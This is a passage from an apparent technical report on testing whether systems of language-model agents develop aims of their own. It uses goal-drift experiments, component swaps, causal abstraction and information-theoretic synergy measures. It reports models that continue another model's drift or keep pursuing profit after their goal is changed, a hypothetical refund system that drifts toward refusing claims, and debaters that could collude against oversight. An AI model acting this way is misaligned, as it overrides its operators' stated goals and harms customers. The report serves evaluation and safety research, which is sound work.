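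Standard measures of reliability don't capture this difference. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent several times on each task and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent scores 0 if it succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. The score measures how predictable the outcome is, regardless of the agent's aim. The paper explicitly excludes questions about an agent's values.

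### Splitting error into bias and variance

A more informative measure compares errors that always go the same way with errors that scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 14, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's answers average 10, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

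Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was true even among attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions take longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. They conclude that failures on long, complex tasks are more likely to look like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

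Groups can change this balance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 12, which makes its incoherence 75%. Averaging 12 answers cuts the variance to 1 and the incoherence to 20%. The group is much more consistent than any one copy, but just as biased. Voting fails on the confusing steps described above because the mistakes that copies share are bias, which more copies don't remove.

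Averaging is harder for a system that takes actions, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. Its models can still vote on proposals before it acts, as they did in MAKER, but not every task divides into moves that models can easily compare.

Low incoherence doesn't prove that a system has an aim either. A clock that is always five minutes slow has an incoherence of zero, but it has no aim. Bias also depends on which answer the experimenter counts as right. To find an aim, the experimenter has to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts so that it still reaches the same outcome.

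### Drifting from a goal

Tests of goal drift come closer to this because they pressure a model to depart from a stated goal over many steps. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), a model manages a simulated investment fund. In one version, it must temporarily pursue profit and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, and mostly through inaction.

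*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. When the whole budget is invested, its drift score is the share held in stocks that serve the wrong goal, so 20% in such stocks gives a score of 0.2. In one test, the stated goal was profit, and messages over 30 steps urged the models to put the environment first. The newer models showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

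Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Their stated goal was still to maximise profit, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted drift when they ran from the start, continued its drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the stated goal. In a second simulation, about the order in which an emergency department treats patients, most models recovered after taking over, so the effect depends on the task.

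In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. A system can therefore keep to an old aim after its owner has changed the goal file, because the log contains many examples of its earlier behaviour.

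All these tests use one model at a time, so they show what a single model can do in a loop. Many newer models can keep to a simple goal without help from a group. The takeover results also show a risk in systems that a component that keeps to its goal when working alone can drift after reading the work of another component that has drifted.

### Asking agents to describe themselves

Perrier and Bennett take a different approach in *Agent Identity Evals*, which mostly compares what an agent says about itself at different times. They propose five scores:

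- Identifiability: how often separate copies started from the same prompt describe themselves in the same way.
- Continuity: how often the agent correctly uses information from earlier in a session.
- Consistency: how often it gives matching answers to different wordings of a question.
- Persistence: how similar its descriptions of its identity and goals are from one session to the next.
- Recovery: how far corrective prompts bring it back after a disturbance.

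The recovery score is 1 minus the ratio of the remaining distance from the original description to the distance just after the disturbance. If a misleading prompt moves the description 0.4 away from the original and a correction brings it back to 0.1 away, the score is 0.75. In the experiments, agents' descriptions of themselves became less like the starting prompt as conversations went on.

The persistence score can miss gradual drift because it divides the change between neighbouring sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. An agent whose stated goal shifts in the same direction by equal amounts over eleven sessions scores 0.9, even though it ends up far from its original goal. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions of its goal scores close to 0. Comparing every session with the original goal would avoid both problems.

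An agent can also state one goal while its behaviour serves another. Some of the models Menon and colleagues tested identified the correct goal after taking over and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones. These models would have looked steady if judged by their self-descriptions, even though the money left in the wrong stocks still served the other goal.

### Replacing a component mid-run

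If an aim belongs to a system rather than to one of its components, it should persist when that component is replaced. A researcher can test this by running the system until it shows a steady tendency, replacing the model in one component while leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the tendency continues. The test is most useful for a tendency that nobody wrote down, because an aim written into the goal file would trivially persist.

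The refund system from the start of this report gradually drifts towards refusing claims. To find out why, an experimenter could replace the model that decides claims with one that approves most of them when it starts afresh. If refusals drop to the new model's usual rate, the old model was responsible. If they stay high, something else is sustaining them, and clearing the log of past decisions in a second copy of the system would show whether the log is the cause.

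The experimenter also has to distinguish an aim from a habit. Suppose a new rule sends every refused claim to a manager, who usually overturns the refusal. A system that only copies past decisions would either keep refusing claims or stop refusing them. A system that aims to pay out less money might start asking for more documents or delaying claims until customers gave up.

Nobody appears to have published a version of this test that measures the aim of a system of several models. The takeovers in *Inherited Goal Drift* come closest, but they replaced the only model in the loop. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through sequences of shopping, travel and search tasks. The new model tended to adopt the old one's habits, such as how detailed its searches were and how often it checked its work. A weak model generally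 did better after inheriting a stronger model's history, and a strong model did worse after inheriting a weaker one's. Replacing the full history with a summary reduced the transfer of habits. Choi and colleagues measured habits and success but did not test whether the models had a goal that differed from their instructions.

Other researchers have replaced components inside multi-agent systems for different reasons. *Agents that Matter* (2026) did so to measure how much each agent contributed to success, and *LatBridge* (2026) studied how agents can keep communicating after one of them gets a new model. Replacing components in a working system is the hardest part of the test to arrange, and both studies did it. They would also need a task in which the system could drift towards an outcome nobody requested, and a way to measure that drift.

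Even a positive result would need to be compared with a single model running in a loop. The takeover experiments show that one model can continue another's drift just by reading its history. If a single model given the refund system's log also starts refusing claims and finds new ways to avoid paying, then the aim persists because of the log, and the other components may contribute nothing.

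## A causal test for a collective agent

An experimenter can tell an aim from a habit by changing what a system's actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test for single agents, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends it to groups. A group passes if a simpler model that replaces its several agents with one still correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes in the system.

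### Changing what an action does

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the variables that directly affect it and some element of chance. An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. For example, someone who turns a barometer's needle by hand intervenes on the reading but doesn't change the weather, even though the two usually change together.

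Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

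An ordinary causal model of this situation has variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which represents the rule that determines it. These mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese being in each place. Pushing the mouse left once changes only its position on that trial. Making the ice more slippery on every trial changes a mechanism, and a mouse that learns from earlier trials can adapt.

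| Mouse ends up where it meant to | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | right |

A mouse that always goes right does as well as possible in the first and last rows, but only a mouse that switches direction in the middle two is adapting. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by cutting links in the model. If the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it stands, a mouse that wants cheese stops responding to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

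The procedure is guaranteed to find the right agents and goals only under strong assumptions. For instance, every agent must choose the best policy in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable in a way the agents can notice.

The test can reveal influence that a diagram without mechanism variables does not show. One proposal for a safer content recommender was to have it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a user model usually learns from past clicks. If people start to react differently to what they see, the user model changes, and so do the recommendations. The user model only makes predictions, but through it the recommender adapts to how it influences people.

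### When a policy counts as an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality. A component's context is the setting of all the other mechanisms, including the other components' policies. The component is an agent if, in every context, its policy is one that the notion of rationality allows for that utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use "best response", which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility in the given context.

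Policies can depend on each other, so a model may have several solutions. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. They could both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each independently pick their own favourite two times out of three. All three are solutions because neither friend can do better by changing only their own policy.

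Any object meets this definition if its utility function is constant. If every outcome is worth 5, every policy is a best response, so even a rock counts as an agent, though describing it this way predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its response to the same inputs differs between at least two contexts. A rock doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a thermostat whose rule never changes.

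But this condition is too weak, because a component whose policy varied haphazardly with the context would still count as a non-trivial agent if the observer assigned it a constant utility function. The observer also needs to name a utility function that some possible behaviour would contradict.

### When a summary is faithful

A hot tap and a cold tap fill a bath. A simple model might replace the two flows with one variable, the total flow. This works for predicting the water's depth, because 3 litres a minute of hot and 2 of cold fill the bath as fast as 1 of hot and 4 of cold. It doesn't work for predicting the temperature, because the same total can give a warm bath or a cold one.

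A causal abstraction is a simpler model that passes this kind of check. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the intervention and then applying it in the simple model. In symbols,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y)).

Here V stands for the detailed variables and V\* for the simple ones. The function τ summarises values, and ω translates an intervention y on the detailed model into one on the simple model. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers and when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several solutions, the simple model must reproduce all of them. The abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one that an experimenter could make in the detailed model.

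On this account, several components form a collective agent if a model that replaces them with one decision-maker is a valid abstraction, and that decision-maker is an agent in the sense above. The components don't need a shared plan or any idea that they belong to a group.

### An actor and a critic

In reinforcement learning, programs learn from rewards. A common design combines a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring, with an actor, which chooses the action. In the simplest version, the actor chooses between actions 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability s₀, and action 1 leads there with probability s₁. Otherwise, the result is state 0. The reward is 1 with probability r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1.

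The critic minimises (R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is its prediction for the chosen action. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average, so the best prediction for action a is

Q(a) = (1 − sₐ)r₀ + sₐr₁.

The actor maximises the critic's prediction, so it chooses action 1 if Q(1) is at least as high as Q(0).

Suppose s₀ = 0.2, s₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.7. The critic predicts 0.22 for action 0 and 0.64 for action 1, and the actor chooses action 1. An experimenter then swaps the two states' chances of reward. The critic's predictions become 0.58 and 0.16, and the actor switches to action 0.

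Neither the actor nor the critic is trying to get the reward. If the experimenter swaps the rewards but holds the critic's predictions at their old values, the actor keeps choosing action 1 and gets a reward 16% of the time, instead of the 58% it would get by switching to action 0. The critic responds to the swap, but only to keep its predictions accurate. The switch to action 0 raises the critic's expected error from 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.13 to 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.24, because a reward that comes 16% of the time is easier to predict than one that comes 58% of the time.

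The pair nevertheless behaves like one agent that maximises reward. Substituting the formula for Q into the actor's rule removes the critic and leaves a rule for choosing the action with the higher expected reward. This holds for any values of s₀, s₁, r₀ and r₁, so the one-agent model gives the right answer after any intervention on them. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn this simpler model as an alternative description of the system, but Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the argument that it is valid.

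The result depends on what the critic predicts for the action the actor doesn't take. The squared error covers only the chosen action, so after the swap a critic could predict 0 for action 0 without increasing its error. The actor would then stay with action 1, and neither the actor nor the critic could do better by changing alone. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by specifying a critic that predicts correctly for both actions.

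The actor and critic together are the clearest example so far of a system with an aim that neither part has. The designer planned this aim by choosing to train the critic on the reward. Many systems of language models have a similar structure, in which one component acts and another assesses the results. If the assessments track some outcome, the whole system may pursue that outcome even if the acting component responds only to the assessments.

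### Sharing a goal is not enough

Two components with the same goal can fail the test that the actor and critic pass. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate agents could get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two solutions, while the one-agent model has only one.

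The pair passes under a different notion of rationality, in which each agent assumes that the other will respond to its choice. Both then choose 1. This may be relevant to AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or can read each other's parameters, since they might predict each other unusually well.

Foresight can also break up a collective agent. A critic that anticipated the actor's response would have a reason to underrate action 0, because action 1 leads to a more predictable reward. Whether a group is one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other, even if their goals stay the same.

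### When a higher-level agent is impossible

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out agency at the higher level. Suppose a simple model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and consider one decision in the simple model. That decision can't belong to a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The policies of the components that make up the decision are fixed, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
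- The summary loses no information about the inputs to the decision, so different detailed inputs always look different in the simple model.

The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, an experimenter can produce each context by some intervention in the detailed model. The components' policies are fixed, so they respond to any given input in the same way in both contexts. The summary keeps every difference between inputs, so the higher-level decision must also respond in the same way in both. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently in at least two contexts.

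To see why the second condition is needed, imagine a clerk who always approves small claims and refuses large ones. A summary records only that a claim arrived and whether the clerk approved it. If the share of small claims falls from 80% to 30%, so does the approval rate. Because the summary omits the size of the claims, the office seems to have adopted a stricter policy, even though the clerk's rule hasn't changed.

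The proposition gives no sufficient conditions for a collective agent to appear. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example of this kind of theorem and leave a fuller theory to future work.

### Five countries and a vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their framework in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their own country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but are harmed by the world total.

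The one-agent model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form. The country's pollution then depends on two numbers, α and δ, through the formula q = α/2 − δQ. The experimenters intervened by reducing individual citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate each set of 1,000 individual changes into a new α for each country, using 1,000 sets for training and 500 others for testing.

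They compared three ways of voting. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and chooses the level with the highest total utility. Median voting takes the middle vote. In the third method, a randomly chosen citizen sets the level alone. The baseline was a prediction that the interventions would make no difference.

| Voting method | Reduction in error | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model |
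|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under VCG voting, each country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind, because the sum of utility functions of this form has the same form. The remaining error must come from the network's imperfect learning. The country's aim may match no citizen's. For example, if one citizen's utility peaks at 10 units and another's at 20, a country of those two might aim for 15. Such a compromise is a fairly mild way for a group's aim to differ from its members' aims.

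The random dictator example shows why a steady aim matters. Each dictator has a utility function of the right form, so the country acts like an agent after every draw. But its aim changes with the dictator, and a model with one fixed aim can't predict who the next dictator will be.

The two good results are weaker evidence of collective agency than they look. The one-agent model can reproduce any five pollution levels exactly if each country has an α of 2(q + δQ). The network can set each α using information about all 1,000 citizens, so with enough training it could fit almost any voting rule that doesn't involve chance, even one that gave people the opposite of what they voted for. A stricter test would let a country's α depend only on its own citizens. VCG voting would still pass, but it isn't clear how well median voting would do. The baseline is also easy to beat. A better one would be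 a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

The causal tests above give yes-or-no answers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead scores how well assuming a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies the intentional stance by comparing two predictions of that behaviour. One assumes the system chooses at random, and the other assumes it pursues a given goal with some degree of skill.

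The second prediction comes from a family of imperfect choosers. In a single decision, each takes an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). A chooser with β = 0 is random, and a very high β makes the best action almost certain. These choosers are as random as they can be for the utility they achieve, so the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its skill. For a decision with n possible actions,

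MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where p_β is the probability that the chooser gives to the action the system actually takes, and E is the average over the system's behaviour. For several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a system chooses between two actions and picks the right one 90% of the time. The best prediction also gives the right action a probability of 90%, so

MEG = 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37 nats.

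A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A system that chooses at random scores 0, and one that is always right scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A system that is right only 10% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that is right 90% of the time, because consistently avoiding an outcome is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently seeking it.

MEG is zero for any outcome the system can't affect, and it doesn't change if someone doubles all the utilities. Larger tasks allow higher scores because they offer more evidence, while easy goals offer less evidence. MacDermott and colleagues found the best policy for reaching a goal in a small grid world and then enlarged the goal from one square to four. The policy's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When the method searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score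 stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained it better than the stated one.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. For example, if a system pursues an outcome next week and can affect it only through what happens tomorrow, it must also show some goal-directedness towards tomorrow's outcome. An experimenter can therefore look for signs of the aim without waiting a week, but it is hard to tell whether the system pursues tomorrow's outcome for its own sake or as a means to the later one.

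The score depends on which outcomes the experimenter measures. A system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the measured outcome is its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A system can also score low because the experimenter did not measure the outcome it pursues. MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could distinguish a system's real goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour, but they leave this to later work.

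### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer must make four choices before deciding whether something is an agent: where the thing ends, which variables could show that it causes its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on how they use it. A fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

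The causal tests also have this problem. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton's method finds an agent when the model of the mouse includes mechanism variables, but not in an equivalent model without them.

One reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be useful. A train's speed depends on whether the observer is on the platform or in another train, but passengers can still work out when it will arrive. But physics has rules for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame for agency. The functions τ and ω supply part of what is missing, because they specify how a claim about the components translates into a claim about the group. Abel and colleagues also suggest that observers could choose the frame that predicts best.

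Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. They also add a second mouse that competes for the cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. But MEG was designed for one agent in an environment that doesn't make decisions.

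Experiments can provide some evidence about which goal an agent has. If the experimenter swaps the cheese for bread, a mouse that only wants cheese will behave differently from one that wants any food. Two descriptions of a goal remain equally well supported only if they predict the same behaviour in every test, although the difference could still matter in untested circumstances. The causal games of Jørgensen and colleagues deal with the second mouse, because they allow policies to depend on each other. Solving these games can still take an enormous amount of computation when there are many possible decisions.

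Looking inside a model doesn't settle the matter either. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose that a policy is goal-directed if it looks like a good way to earn infrequent rewards, since earning these requires planning ahead. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving some a training signal from every token and others a signal from only one. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. But this shows how each model was trained, which is only indirect evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers couldn't identify a network's task from its parameters.

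Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. In the shop's loop, for example, the aim was mostly in a text file, so a search of the models' parameters would have missed it. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them only in suitable settings. But they prefer to simulate many interacting agents and study how behaviour develops, without defining a goal first.

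### What a test on language models would need

Nobody appears to have applied the full test to a system of language models. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss doing so only as a possible use of their framework. Researchers have tested single agents for goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, for example, combines tests of one agent's behaviour with an examination of its internal activity.

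Suppose the system that drifts towards refusing refunds has one component that summarises each claim, another that decides it and a third that reviews the decision. An experimenter suspects that the components are together minimising the money the company pays out, although nobody told them to. To test this, the experimenter would first have to decide what counts as part of the system, including whether the log of past decisions does, and choose which outcomes to measure.

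The components' policies are also difficult to describe, because a language model's policy covers every prompt it could receive and nobody can write it out in full. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each whole policy as a single move in a larger game. Here the moves might be "approve most claims", "refuse most claims" and "ask for more documents". Language models also don't always choose the best option, so the definition of rationality would have to allow for choices that are nearly the best.

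The experimenter then has to change the effects of the system's actions, in a way the components can learn about. Suppose the average claim is £50, and a new rule charges the company £60 for every refusal. A system that minimises spending should start to approve claims. The one-agent model could predict the result of one such change by luck, so it would have to predict the results of many, including some the experimenter hadn't used to build it. The experimenter also needs to restrict the translation between the two models in advance, to avoid the excessive freedom of the voting simulation.

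To test whether the aim belongs to the system or to one component, the experimenter could reuse the frozen-critic method, giving the deciding component the new rule but only old messages from the other two. If that component still adapts, it may have the aim by itself. If it adapts only when the others can also respond, the adaptation depends on their interaction. The experimenter would still need the solo loop as a baseline.

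The test's result can depend on what counts as a change of policy. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works. If each call is a separate decision and the whole prompt is its input, the component's policy is fixed too. The proposition then rules out a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction that keeps all the information in the prompts. But the experimenter could treat a month's handling of refunds as one decision, and the log as how the system learns about new rules. The policy can then change from month to month, and the system may pass. The second description seems better suited to a question about long-term aims, but the experimenter should choose it before seeing the results.

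The framework also describes policies that have settled, and doesn't model how they get there. Agents that learn from each other can cycle between policies without ever settling. A refund system whose policies are still changing might not yet have a stable aim for the test to find.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their results to check AI debates, in which two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters formed a collective agent with some other aim. Two debaters with fixed policies might meet the conditions of the proposition, which would rule out such an agent. The proposition would not rule one out for debaters still in training, because their policies can change in response to each other.

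## An information test for what only the whole carries

The causal test requires an experimenter who can change what a system's actions lead to, but often the only evidence available is a log of what each component did. A log is enough to look for synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly about an outcome and that no part carries alone. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of language models playing a guessing game. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that an AI system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergy about an outcome relevant to the task.

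### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that X carries about Y. One reliable witness to a fair coin toss supplies 1 bit about it, and two together still supply only 1 bit, because the second repeats the first.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to track such overlaps, now called partial information decomposition. Information that only one source carries is unique, information that both carry is redundant, and information that only the combination carries is synergistic. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters. If both contain the same message, the second is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither reveals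 the message alone, so the information is synergistic.

The standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Toss two fair coins and ask whether they differ:

| First coin | Second coin | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | no |
| heads | tails | yes |
| tails | heads | yes |
| tails | tails | no |

Before anyone looks at the coins, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Someone who sees only that the first coin landed heads still faces even odds, so that coin carries 0 bits about the answer. The same is true of the second coin. Someone who sees both coins knows the answer, so the pair carries 1 bit. Because neither coin carries any information about the answer alone, none of that bit can be unique or redundant, and all of it is synergy.

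Most cases are less tidy. For two sources, the decomposition has to satisfy

I(X₁; Y) = unique₁ + redundant

I(X₂; Y) = unique₂ + redundant

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergy.

The left-hand sides can be calculated from the data, which leaves three equations with four unknowns. The analyst therefore has to choose a formula for one of the parts, usually the redundancy. Williams and Beer's formula takes the smaller amount of information that either source carries about each possible outcome, then averages those amounts across outcomes. A simpler formula, minimum mutual information, uses the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

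### Three tests on a log

For the first test, Riedl took every pair of agents and calculated how much synergy their current guesses carried about their next two guesses taken together. A group's score is the median over all its pairs. This test can't detect synergy that needs three or more agents.

The second test comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It needs a variable V that summarises the whole group, such as the total of its guesses. The score is the whole's prediction of its own future minus the sum of its parts' predictions:

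S = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where Xₖ is the state of agent k. One of Rosas and colleagues' examples is a row of bits that change at random, except that the number of 1s usually stays even if it was even and odd if it was odd. If this holds 90% of the time, knowing whether the count is even now supplies 0.53 bits about whether it will be even next. No single bit carries any information about that, so the score is 0.53.

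A positive score shows synergy under any redundancy formula that meets a few basic conditions, so the user doesn't have to choose one. A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum of the parts' predictions counts shared information repeatedly, which can outweigh any synergy. If ten agents all hold the same random bit and never change it, the whole gives 1 bit of information about its own future, the parts' predictions add up to 10 bits, and the score is −9.

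Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the excess back. When they tested this correction on schools of ten fish, with the centre of the school as V, the average score rose from −0.01 to 0.98. However, the correction again requires a redundancy formula. They used minimum mutual information, which takes the smallest amount that any one fish carries and treats it as information all ten share. The correction then adds nine times that amount, whether or not the fish carry the same information.

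The score can be positive even when the parts don't interact. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and left on a table, and V is the number of heads. Because the coins stay as they landed, the current count predicts the later count perfectly. That gives 1.5 bits of information, since the three possible counts have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Each coin alone carries 0.5 bits about the count, so the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The synergy is real, since one coin isn't enough to know the count, but the coins have no effect on each other. Riedl's V is also a total, so a positive score alone would be weak evidence of coordination.

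The third test takes three agents at a time. It measures how much information their current guesses jointly carry about the next value of V, then subtracts the information carried by the most informative pair. If anything is left over, no pair carries all the information that the three carry together. Riedl also divides the three agents' joint information by the uncertainty in V to get a score called total stability. This score includes redundant and unique information as well as synergy, so a high value means that the agents' behaviour predicts the group's next result, but doesn't mean that only the whole can predict it.

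### What the shuffled controls rule out

Short logs make random guesses look synergistic. With 15 observations and two categories per agent, a standard approximation puts this apparent synergy at about 0.3 bits for a pair of agents. Riedl therefore compared each group's scores with scores from shuffled copies of its log.

One kind of shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's total for that round but removes the record of who guessed what. If the real score is higher than the scores of these shuffled copies, it depends on particular agents behaving in consistent ways and can't be explained by the sequence of totals alone.

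The other kind disrupts timing. In the paper's main text, Riedl describes shifting the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's own habits but stops them lining up with the others'. Beating these copies would rule out the two-coins explanation, in which each agent is predictable but nothing connects them. The appendix instead describes rearranging short blocks of rounds for all the agents together, which keeps the agents aligned within each block but breaks up longer patterns, including each agent's own habits. A group of agents with strong habits and no coordination could therefore beat those copies.

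Riedl also guards against this by removing each agent's steady upward or downward trend before testing, and by subtracting the behaviour of a simple program that always guesses the middle of the remaining range.

### Ten agents and a hidden total

In the game, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. Each sees only its own past guesses and whether the group's total was "too high" or "too low". If the target is 207 and all ten agents switch between 20 and 21 together, the total swings between 200 and 210 forever. The group can win if the agents stop making the same guess, for example if seven settle on 21 and three on 20.

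Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the goal and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a short biography, such as one of a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt also told agents to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

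| Prompt | Groups with significant pairwise synergy | Whole-minus-parts score above shuffled copies | Total stability above shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | yes (p < 0.001) | no |
| Persona | 44% | yes (p < 0.001) | no |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | yes (p = 0.02) | yes (p < 0.001) |

Stability was the clearest sign of coordination in the experiment, but it was not a sign of synergy. It rose only when the prompt told agents to think about the others, and that condition had the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy. Under the same prompt, three agents carried essentially no more information about the group's next result than the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that the stability came from agents aligning with the shared feedback, which makes their behaviour robust but redundant.

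A separate statistical model measured whether some agents consistently guessed higher or lower than the others, or changed their guesses at different rates. These differences were more common when agents had personas, and most common when they also thought about the other agents. Which personas a group had didn't seem to matter.

The whole-minus-parts result is weaker than its p-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The evidence comes from combining many groups that each show a slight effect in the same direction. With trends removed, the median group scored 0.07 bits higher than its shuffled copies.

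A group can also beat its shuffled copies while its own score is negative, and Rosas and colleagues' guarantee covers only positive scores. The largest margin was 4.88 bits, but V had only two categories, so the group's score could not exceed 1 bit and the copies must have scored far below zero. This is expected, because the formula subtracts ten estimates that short logs inflate.

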